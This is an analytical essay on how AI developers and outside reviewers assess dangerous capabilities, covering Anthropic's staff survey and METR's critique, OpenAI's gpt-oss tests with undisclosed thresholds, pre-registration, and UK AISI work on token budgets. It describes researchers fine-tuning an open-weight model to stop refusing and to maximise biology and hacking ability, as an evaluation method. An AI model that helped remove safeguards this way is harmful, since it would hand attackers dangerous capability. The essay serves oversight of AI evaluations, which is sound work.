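METR's most serious objection to the form was that its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone would tick that box whether they thought the chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher was 1% or 45%, so even the same answer from all 16 people can't show that the probability is very low.

The answers count against most staff having thought the model was ready. But they don't distinguish a remote possibility from something close to a coin toss, because they are about equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio near one). A company deciding what safeguards it needs would treat those two cases very differently.

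More respondents would not have solved this, since 1,600 people choosing the same answer would fit the same range. A larger sample would help show how well the respondents represent everyone else at the company. If the 16 had been a random sample of technical staff, the 95% confidence interval for zero positive answers would still allow for up to about one in five of all technical staff answering positively. With the original five positive answers, the interval runs from about 14% to 56%. METR listed the small sample as a minor issue and the missing lower options as a significant one, which seems right.

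Anthropic could reply that replacing an entry-level researcher is a long way from causing a catastrophe. To use invented figures, suppose there was a 45% chance that the model could replace such a researcher, a 10% chance that it could then automate most research, and a 5% chance that this would cause a catastrophe. The combined chance would be about 0.2%, which many people would call very low. But Anthropic gave no figures of its own. It wrote that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood, and it based its conclusion on the model's limits.

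METR also thought the survey had asked about too narrow a danger. AI systems might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the overall direction of research. This would fall short of full automation but could still speed up progress enormously, and showing that Opus 4.6 can't replace a whole researcher doesn't rule it out. METR thought AI research was probably a good early proxy for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this, ideally with evidence comparing fields.

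Readers could see part of the problem with the scale from the published wording. Anthropic described the question in both documents as whether replacement was possible "with over 50% probability", so an attentive reader could work out that a "no" might mean 40%, but only someone with the questionnaire could know that staff had no way to answer 1%.

### METR's verdict

METR (2026) published its findings in May, under a confidentiality agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion that there was a "very low" risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field, but added, "we think the evidence presented in the report is inadequate to establish this". With only that evidence, METR would likely have disagreed with the conclusion.

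METR agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence from outside Anthropic. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared an analysis of how staff used the model, results on a general index of capability, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material meaningful but still needed the outside evidence to reach its conclusion. Without that evidence, it would likely have asked for much more information and rated some of the issues as critical, a grade it otherwise didn't use.

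The weakness of the survey mattered even though Anthropic was right. The most persuasive evidence, months of uneventful public use, did not yet exist when Anthropic released the model in February. The people making that decision had to rely mainly on the survey and on impressions of the model's work.

The method also has to work for later models. If staff had privately put the chance at 40%, the form would have recorded the same unanimous result. A company that used the form again on a more capable model could be reassured by the same weak evidence when the conclusion might no longer be true. Anthropic expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the threshold, so it knew it would soon need a method that could detect this.

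Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crossed the threshold would require a written case on the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own, along with a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had. Anthropic sensibly promised to write the case whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so that compliance wouldn't depend on a difficult and subjective judgement. The survey therefore mattered less for deciding on safeguards, and the company had less reason to want a particular answer. But the "very low" in the section on automated research still lacked support.

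### When judgement is the best evidence available

Anthropic had good reasons to survey its staff. Automated tests need tasks with clear goals that a computer can grade. Staff said Opus 4.6 lacked the ability to manage a week of ambiguous work and an understanding of the organisation's priorities, both of which are hard to turn into a benchmark. A researcher who has spent weeks delegating work to a model may know things about it that no available score captures, and Anthropic thought studying real use inside the company could eventually be more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks.

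Anthropic also pointed out that it already relies on expert judgement in biology, through red-teaming and trials of how much a model helps people. The comparison with trials is limited because the staff survey asked experts for the conclusion itself. In a trial, experts grade work without deciding the result in advance, and the group with the model can do worse than expected.

METR (2026) also considers surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, because they are cheap and can be run inside AI companies on questions that would otherwise be intractable. Between February and April, it ran its own survey, asking 349 technical workers how much AI tools had increased the speed and value of their work.

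Its results also show how easily self-reports go wrong. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the medians for three questions about the value of the work were between 1.4 and 2 times. Two of the value questions did not produce roughly equivalent answers, though METR had designed them to. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

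In a 2025 trial, METR found that developers overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. This might help Anthropic, because if its staff also tended to overrate AI, their doubts about Opus 4.6 would be more convincing. But the developers were judging their own work, while Anthropic's staff had to predict what a model could do with tools that didn't exist yet. METR is especially sceptical that people can make such predictions well for a model they have barely used.

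METR suggested that Anthropic improve the staff survey by adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or by letting people write in any percentage. It also suggested surveying more people, describing how long each had used the model and with what access, and wording the questions neutrally. After its own survey, METR recommended asking managers or productivity specialists as well, who might give more grounded answers than people judging their own output. It also wanted indicators that don't depend on opinion, such as how efficiently new algorithms use computing power and how much a company spends on research inputs.

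A reviewer who meets a sentence like "none of the participants" can ask for the record behind it:

- the full questionnaire, including its title, its introduction and every answer on offer
- the first answers, before anyone discussed them
- who received a follow-up, why, and what the messages said
- how many people changed their answer, in each direction, and how many gave none
- how long each person had used the model, and which version
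- the pattern of answers that would have led to the opposite conclusion

Anthropic had no good answer to the last of these. It had not set a threshold for the survey beforehand, and said only that it would "broadly expect" a model that had crossed the line to receive "many" positive answers from staff across most or all areas. It is unclear whether five out of 16 counts as "many".

None of this would reveal a trade secret or help anyone build a weapon, so the usual reasons for withholding test details are weak here. Anthropic might need to protect its employees' identities, but it could publish totals and the wording of its messages without identifying anyone.

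### What Anthropic changed

METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers the Risk Report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version assumes Anthropic would make two corrections that METR expected, stating that one respondent had never answered directly and restoring the word "modest". The survey had asked about modest improvements to the harness, but the Risk Report dropped the word, which made the result sound slightly stronger. METR withdrew those two objections in the updated version but kept its overall verdict. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since corrected the public report.

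According to METR, the system card for Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports a larger survey, a poll of 130 people on the messaging service Slack. This addresses the earlier survey's small sample, but the lowest answer respondents could choose would matter more than the 114 additional people.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer contributed per day by the second quarter of 2026. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures quantity and not quality. A measure that overstates gains can help rule out a large acceleration only while it stays low. An eightfold rise is too high for that, but outsiders can still track the figure from quarter to quarter.

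The system cards since then begin with comparisons. The executive summary of Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, an earlier release. If that's right, any valid evidence that Fable 5 can't automate research also applies to Opus 5. A reviewer then has to check the evidence on Fable 5 and, if that is also a comparison, keep going back until they find a test result.

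In its August Risk Report, Anthropic reported signs that its models were getting better at automated research, according to Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic's public mission, can request an outside review of the report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the Trust had not requested one and thought it should next time.

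In the executive summary of its 1 September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that the findings of METR, an outside tester, were "consistent with" its own assessment. METR's tests helped make the February conclusion believable, so citing them is better than asking staff. But "consistent with" could describe a result far below the level of concern or one just short of it, and a reviewer would need METR's figures to know which.

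## Fixing the threshold in advance: OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

Anthropic ran its staff survey without deciding beforehand how many positive answers would count as a warning. OpenAI said it had set a threshold before judging gpt-oss-120b, a model it released in August 2025, but it did not tell its outside reviewer what the threshold was.

A pre-registration is a dated record of the measure, analysis and threshold that testers will use, written before they run the test. It stops them from seeing the results first and then choosing whichever measure, analysis or threshold suits them.

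### Could an attacker make the model dangerous?

gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and train it further. OpenAI cannot withdraw it or add safeguards later. Testing only the released version, which refuses many dangerous requests, would therefore show little about what a determined attacker could do with it.

So OpenAI's researchers took the role of an attacker with technical skill and a large budget. They trained private versions of the model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible at biology or hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

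They wanted to know whether these versions came near the "High" level, which in biology means meaningful help for novices. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, bars the release of a High model until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. That would be difficult with a model that anyone can retrain, so a High rating could have stopped the release.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that neither the biology version nor the hacking version reached High. The hacking result was fairly clear, because no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The biology result was closer. The table combines the expert scores in the paper with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

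| Biology test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | about 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% (80th percentile) or 80% (most common answers) | Above 63%, below 80% |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published protocols | 42% (median) or 54% | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

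These are real measurements, and some of them could have turned out differently. But the verdict depends on which expert score counts and how the five results combine, and OpenAI did not publish its rule. This model was below High if a model has to beat the experts on both protocol tests, but it was High if beating them on any three tests is enough and 63% is the score to beat on tacit knowledge.

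OpenAI also compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. Gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on all the others. On a set of tests from SecureBio, the two models did about equally well. The comparison is useful only if o3 really was below High, and OpenAI had never explained that judgment, as Stein-Perlman complained at the time.

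### METR's 17 recommendations

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of test runs. The preliminary results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model fine-tuned in the same way. The reviewers also questioned the OpenAI researchers for an hour.

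OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

METR made 17 recommendations: seven on elicitation, six on additional tests, one on reducing risk, and three requests for information. It marked six as urgent:

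- check that the ProtocolQA results are robust
- train the biology version on material closer to ProtocolQA
- plot how scores change as the model gets more computing time per question
- state what the tests assume about the attacker's computing power, skill and data
- separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability
- give clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and justify them

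ProtocolQA appears twice because o3 had beaten the experts on the other three biology tests but fallen short on this one. METR thought ProtocolQA might therefore decide whether a model counted as High. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and ran all the models again. The correction was justified, but it also lowered the models' scores on the test that mattered most, and outsiders need a record of changes like this.

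METR wrote that, according to the model card, OpenAI had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table shows eight. The most likely reason for the difference is the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR considers only partly addressed. According to the card, OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had called urgent.

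Such totals are evidence about process. METR was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of its six urgent requests, and those responses improved the tests. Meeting the sixth, which remained unresolved, would have let readers check the conclusion.

### From a holistic process to secret thresholds

When METR asked for the criteria, OpenAI replied it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". Wallace and colleagues use almost the same words in the paper. METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, and OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them.

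Both answers could be true, because under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI makes an overall judgement on all the evidence, including test scores. But then a model could cross a threshold without being classified as High, so readers would also need to know when OpenAI's judgement can override the scores.

METR's account of this exchange is incomplete. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to send its post to OpenAI for approval. The post's passage about the criteria for High originally mentioned differences between the draft and the published paper. OpenAI asked METR to remove this reference because it considers its drafts confidential, and METR did. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

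An undisclosed pre-registration is process evidence. OpenAI could have truthfully written "internal pre-registered thresholds" whether its threshold on ProtocolQA was 54% or 90%, and whether it chose the number a year before the test or the day before. The phrase does carry some information, since a company that honestly follows its own thresholds would have to report a result that crossed them. But readers have to trust OpenAI about what the thresholds were, when it set them and whether it kept to them, and pre-registration is meant to make that trust unnecessary. An undisclosed pre-registration also doesn't supply the falsification conditions that Reed and colleagues found missing from all three 2025 reports.

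### What to write down

A pre-registration that outsiders can check has seven parts. Most of them correspond to something that varied or changed in the gpt-oss tests.

| Part | What the developer records | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The test, its version, the number of questions and the grading method | OpenAI corrected ProtocolQA during the work |
| Model version | The exact version under test | The paper used a near-final version and the model card used the released one, so their scores are not exactly comparable |
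| Elicitation | Tools, extra training, attempts and computing time | OpenAI let models browse the web but blocked sites that might contain answers |
| Analysis | How to count refusals, average the runs, treat uncertainty and combine tests | The five biology results pointed in different directions |
| Threshold | The score that would change the verdict, with a reason | On tacit knowledge, the models fell between two expert scores |
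| Date | When the developer fixed all this, and when testing began | A threshold chosen after the results proves nothing |
| Custodian | Who holds the record and can show that nobody altered it | OpenAI kept its own |

A little arithmetic shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that a model really is dangerous and that there are five defensible ways to analyse its results, each with a 20% chance of wrongly placing it below the threshold. A developer that commits to one analysis in advance will wrongly clear the model 20% of the time. A developer that can choose afterwards will find a reassuring analysis unless all five place the model above the threshold. If the analyses are independent, the chance of finding at least one is:

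1 − 0.8⁵ = 1 − 0.33 = 0.67, or 67%

Five analyses of the same transcripts would tend to agree, so the real figure would usually lie between 20% and 67%. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team will naturally look for faults in the test after an alarming score but may not after a reassuring one. Critics can likewise pick whichever of the five analyses makes a safe model look worst.

### Who should hold the record

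The simplest approach is to publish the record before testing, so that anyone can compare the result with the threshold without relying on a reviewer. Disclosing a percentage on a named test would not help anyone build a weapon, and OpenAI had already published the experts' scores. Registering a threshold is meant to let journalists and regulators hold the company to it, even though the company may not want that.

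The plan is harder to publish if it describes a secret test or reveals which steps of a dangerous task are the most difficult. The developer could then give the plan to an outside reviewer, who would later confirm whether the developer had followed it. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, who must be free to report bad news. METR's agreement on gpt-oss would not have met that condition, because OpenAI had to approve what METR published.

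Developers could also combine the two. Economists register experiments with the AEA RCT Registry (2025), which keeps a public history of each entry. In one entry, an analysis plan was replaced with another between 30 July and 11 September 2025. The registry shows both dates and a hash for each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone edits them. An AI developer could publish the hash of its plan before testing and the plan itself afterwards. The developer could cheat by registering several plans and revealing only the most convenient, so the custodian would also have to disclose how many there were.

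### What medical researchers did with their registered outcomes

Many countries require medical researchers to register trials in advance, including the outcomes they will measure. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined how well this works. They compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with each trial's protocol or registry entry from before it began.

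They found discrepancies that called for a correction in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The trial researchers had specified 97 primary outcomes, the main results a trial is designed to measure, and correctly reported 74 of them (76%). They correctly reported 55% of secondary outcomes, and added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new.

The 87% includes minor lapses, and Goldacre's team did not judge whether the switches altered any trial's conclusions. By a stricter count, 13 trials (19%) left at least one primary outcome unreported. The team treated a change as correct if the researchers declared it, since there are often good reasons to change an outcome. But the researchers had declared only about 14% of the new outcomes.

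Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. The *New England Journal* said that it uses its judgement to decide which outcomes to report, an approach similar to OpenAI's "holistic process".

These researchers switched outcomes even though anyone could usually look up the original records. A company that keeps its thresholds secret has less reason to stick to them. Goldacre's team needed only one to seven hours to check a trial, but outsiders can't do that check when the record is private.

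### A laboratory trial with two answers

Active Site, a research nonprofit, pre-registered a direct test of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that used low-risk materials to model the steps in making a virus. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The scientists who graded the work did not know who had used AI.

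The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues then did a post-hoc analysis, one they had not planned before seeing the results. They pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval, this model's equivalent of a confidence interval, was 0.74 to 2.62.

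Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains why the two results can differ. Very few people complete all three tasks, so one or two lucky participants can change that result. The individual tasks provide more data, and the AI group did better on four of the five, but they are less direct evidence about whether someone could make a virus.

The trial was also too small. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With the low success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups, so they also expected AI to help much more than it appeared to.

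A developer could quote the primary endpoint to say that AI gave novices no help, and a critic could quote the 1.42 to say that it helped by 42%. Readers can see from the registration that the primary endpoint was the planned test and the 1.42 came later. Both ranges include no effect and a doubling, so neither result shows whether AI helped. Registering the endpoint also did not establish how much help would be dangerous, and Hong and colleagues note that experts have no agreed definition of meaningful help. The results apply to mid-2025 models, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable.

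Hong and colleagues say that they registered the trial with AsPredicted, an outside registry, before participants started work (entry 235922). They registered a detailed analysis plan after the trial had begun, but before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group (entry 249463). Their paper gives links to the registration appendix, the plan and the computer code, and it discloses several changes. Two of them affect the primary endpoint:

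- They replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes. This cannot have hidden a benefit on the primary endpoint, because the AI group did slightly worse.
- After the trial they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had been working with too little of one material.

The lower virus threshold deserves more scrutiny because producing virus was one of the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues changed it while they were blind to the groups, so they couldn't have known which group would benefit. Under Goldacre's rule, a declared change also counts as correct reporting. A reviewer could still ask how many people in each group met the original threshold, but OpenAI's reviewers couldn't ask a similar question about gpt-oss because they never saw an original threshold.

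### When the tests change

Fixed thresholds become outdated as tests change. During the gpt-oss work, OpenAI corrected ProtocolQA, moved to a newer version of the virology test and introduced TroubleshootingBench. A threshold fixed a year earlier would have referred to tests OpenAI no longer used and left out a new one that was probably better.

OpenAI also changed which other companies' models it compared gpt-oss with. It wanted to know whether gpt-oss would give the public more dangerous biological ability than existing open-weight models. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Two stronger open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, then came out. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what was available.

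Ignoring the new models would have been silly, and OpenAI disclosed that it had added them. But it could have set a rule beforehand, such as comparing gpt-oss with every leading open model available a week before release. That would have produced the same comparison without leaving the choice to a company that wanted to release its model.

METR says that a developer would ideally publish its thresholds and not revise them for each new model, but that this is difficult when new tests arrive. As a compromise, it would let the developer update the thresholds regularly, as long as it shares the new numbers with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them.

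This answers most of the objection. A developer can change anything until testing starts, and can still correct a faulty test afterwards if it records the change and reports the result with and without the correction. The compromise adds little work, since a developer that has pre-registered its thresholds has already written them down.

### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI has since become more open about biology. Its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra gives four numerical thresholds for High. Three of them (54%, 80% and 36.4%) were in the gpt-oss model card 13 months earlier, so readers can see that OpenAI did not invent them to suit Astra's scores.

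The earlier publication falls short of a pre-registration, because in 2025 OpenAI described only the 36.4% as an indicative threshold. It presented the other two figures as expert baselines, so outsiders can't tell whether they were also the secret thresholds for gpt-oss. OpenAI also had a choice of two baselines on the tacit knowledge test. For Astra it used the score of the experts' most common answers, which was 80%. Astra scored 63.3%, below that baseline but just above the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, the kind of baseline OpenAI used for the other three tests. OpenAI classified Astra as High anyway, but the choice of baseline could decide the verdict on a weaker model.

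OpenAI has described its highest level of hacking ability, "Critical", in words. In August 2026 it said that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability. On 1 September it said that a model reaches the level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the level, the first model to do so according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and confirmed this in its *Safety overview* (2026) when it released the model two days later.

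Neither condition contains a number, so a reader can't tell how close GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI placed at High, came to the threshold. "Many" systems could mean five or fifty. This matters less for Astra, because a company that declares its own model dangerous is acting against its commercial interest. Before OpenAI tests its next model, a reviewer could ask how many systems count as "many", which ones count as well protected, and how many attempts the model will get.

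## Asking how hard the testers tried: token budgets at the UK AI Security Institute

A threshold fixed in advance means little if the testers don't try hard to reach it. OpenAI's phrase about Astra, "a variety of elicitation methods", would be equally true if the model had worked on each task for a minute or a week. A reviewer needs to know the elicitation budget, meaning the tokens, attempts, tools and staff effort the testers used.

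Tokens are the easiest of these to count. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, and a token budget is the most text a model may read and write on one task before the testers stop the run. If a model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks with a budget of a million tokens, the 70 failures may include tasks it could never do and tasks it was halfway through when its tokens ran out, and the score doesn't separate them. A failure is therefore weak evidence of inability until the reader knows how much effort went into the attempt.

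In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured how much the token budget affects test results.

### What AISI tested

AISI's work on token budgets began with hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes its joint study with the security company Irregular. Each organisation ran some of its private hacking tasks on models from November 2025 and earlier. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps in which the model acts and sees the result). Older models had tended to stall early, so a bigger budget mostly added cost. Newer models kept solving more tasks as the budget grew, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

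In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the question to other fields. They tested six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, with the same harness and prompts on five public benchmarks of up to 100 tasks each. Each model attempted every task five times without being told whether its answers were right and five times with that feedback. They also reused AISI's results on 71 short hacking challenges and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

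Three simple techniques let the models use the extra tokens. The budgets were large, from 5 million to 30 million tokens on the public benchmarks and up to 100 million on the hacking tests. When a run's history grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. A model could also submit up to 999 answers in a run, although the run ended early if the model kept giving the same answer.

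A run counted as successful once it produced a correct answer, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one, so the measured success rate can't fall as the budget grows. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks, but their conclusions about larger budgets did not change.

### How much the extra tokens bought

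The table compares the usual published budget with the largest one in the experiment. Gains are averages across the six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which uses points on its own scale.

| Benchmark | Content | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
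| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. The two software gains are small partly because they are measured from token budgets at the top of the usual range. By the same estimate, published budgets go as low as about 900,000 tokens for TerminalBench and about 470,000 for SWE-Bench Pro.

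AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary published in early July, gives figures that look much bigger. It reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and by about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks, for which it cites Humanity's Last Exam up to 5 million tokens. It doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases.

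The gains of 22% on Humanity's Last Exam and 25% on TerminalBench are almost certainly relative. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, so it can't have risen by 22 points over the last part of that range. On TerminalBench, the models solved about 66% of tasks in a single run at 10 million tokens. If that was a relative gain of 25%, the score rose by 13 points, from about 53%. A reader who took the 25% for percentage points would think the gain was nearly twice as large.

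HealthBench is the exception to the general pattern, since all six models plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. Defensive security may be another exception. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) concludes that a larger budget helped some models attack systems but did not improve the investigation of attacks in the same way.

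The HealthBench plateau applies to models working in a single run without tools. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten separate runs and kept the best, the share of tasks on which a model passed a set score rose from 50% to 78%. Some of that rise may be due to erratic grading by the AI model that marked the answers. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the grader's errors were as often harsh as generous and so cancel out, but they don't cancel when only the best of ten marks counts.

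### Two hours or fourteen

Token budgets also change a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would take. AISI uses an 80% success rate for its short hacking tasks. It estimates that the best current models have a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer set its threshold at 8 hours, the same models would be well below it with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one.

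The measured speed of progress also depends on the token budget. AISI had earlier estimated, with 2.5 million tokens per task, that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, it found that the doubling rate was about 60% higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a horizon that doubled every 80 days at the smaller budget would double every 50 days at the larger one. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and 40 to 50 days at the larger one.

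These horizons come from a curve fitted to results on narrow hacking tasks. AISI calculated the small-budget figures by ignoring successes that came after the cutoff, but a model told it had only 2.5 million tokens might have solved some tasks using fewer tokens. The 2-hour figure may therefore be somewhat too low for a model working under a real limit, though this is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

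The trend is steeper because newer models make better use of a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve harder tasks and do so more consistently, while savings in tokens per task are less regular. Two models that perform similarly at a small budget can therefore differ widely at a large one. When Anthropic writes that a new model "differed only modestly" from an earlier one, a reviewer should ask what budget each model had.

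### Why a cap hides the longest tasks

AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. The points scatter widely around a power law:

tokens needed = k × (human time)ᵇ

The constant k sets the overall level of token use, and b determines how quickly the number of tokens needed grows with the time a person takes to do the task. AISI estimates b at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if b is 1.0, and about five times as many if b is 0.7.

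AISI's simulated network attack gives a rough value for k. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Working down from that one point gives the following needs, set against a cap of 2.5 million:

| Human time | Tokens if b = 1.0 | Tokens if b = 0.7 | Result with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.25 million | 1.1 million | Finished |
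| 1 hour | 1.5 million | 3.7 million | Finished only if b = 1.0 |
| 4 hours | 6 million | 9.7 million | Cut off |
| 20 hours | 30 million | 30 million | Cut off |

A model that could do all four tasks would score 25% or 50%, and its failures would all be on the longest ones. We would expect the same pattern from a model that can't sustain long work. The testers could tell the two apart by raising the cap.

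The exponent, b, is less certain than its two decimal places imply. In AISI's illustration of its law, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the time by 60 and the tokens by about 1,000, which would need a b of about 1.7. *Think Fast* (2026) separately estimates, from reasoning tokens, that tasks that take humans ten times as long use about fifteen times the tokens, which gives a b of roughly 1.2. AISI's fit also includes only tasks that some model solved. It leaves out long tasks that needed more tokens than anyone allowed, which would make the fitted line flatter than the true relationship.

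With any of these values, the longest tasks still run out of tokens first, but the cutoff falls in a different place. At 1.7, the cap in the table would start to limit tasks at about four and a half hours instead of one or two.

### Checking whether the curve is still rising

A score is a lower bound on a model's ability if the curve is still rising when the testers stop. McFadyen and colleagues use a check that needs only two scores, one at the cap and one at half the cap:

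growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 44% at 25 million tokens and 47% at 50 million, the growth is 3 ÷ log₁₀(2), or about 10 points, so 47% is clearly not the limit. They count growth below 1 point as a plateau.

By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the short hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, as were all six on TerminalBench at 10 million. Three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were still improving. The two that had levelled off were the oldest, which seemed unable to get further, and the newest, which had already completed most of the steps.

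It is hard to tell whether a curve is flat. If a score grows by 1 point per tenfold increase in the token budget, the last doubling adds 0.3 points, or one or two successes in 500 runs (100 tasks with five runs each). On the 12 FrontierMath tasks, one late success is enough to change a model's label from "plateau" to "still rising".

The harness can also cause a flat curve. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, more than nine in ten unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer, with tokens left in the budget. Those runs used one set of instructions, and McFadyen and colleagues caution that the model might do better with other harnesses.

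### What to ask the developer for

Reviewers can't do even the two-score check on most published results. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources that reported scores on the benchmarks they studied, including model reports, leaderboards and papers. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, 47 gave no time limit and 34 did not say how many runs the model had at each task. Some developers do better; Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, stated a budget of a million tokens per task on TerminalBench, according to the same survey.

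Leaving out the budget can make a score look too high as well as too low. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, notes that OpenAI reports some hacking scores as "pass@12", which counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 46% chance of at least one success in 12. The paper accepts pass@12 as a legitimate upper bound for judging risk, but readers can't reconstruct the score without knowing the tokens and turns allowed in each attempt.

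A reviewer can put the whole elicitation budget into eight requests:

| Request | What the developer should give |
|---|---|
| Tokens | The cap on each run, and whether it covers everything the model reads as well as what it writes |
| Attempts | Runs per task, answers allowed per run, and whether the model learned that an answer was wrong |
| Tools | Everything the model could use, such as a command line, a browser or specialist software |
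| Harness | The software and its settings, including how it handles long histories, since different harnesses give different scores |
| Fine-tuning | Any further training for the test, and on what material |
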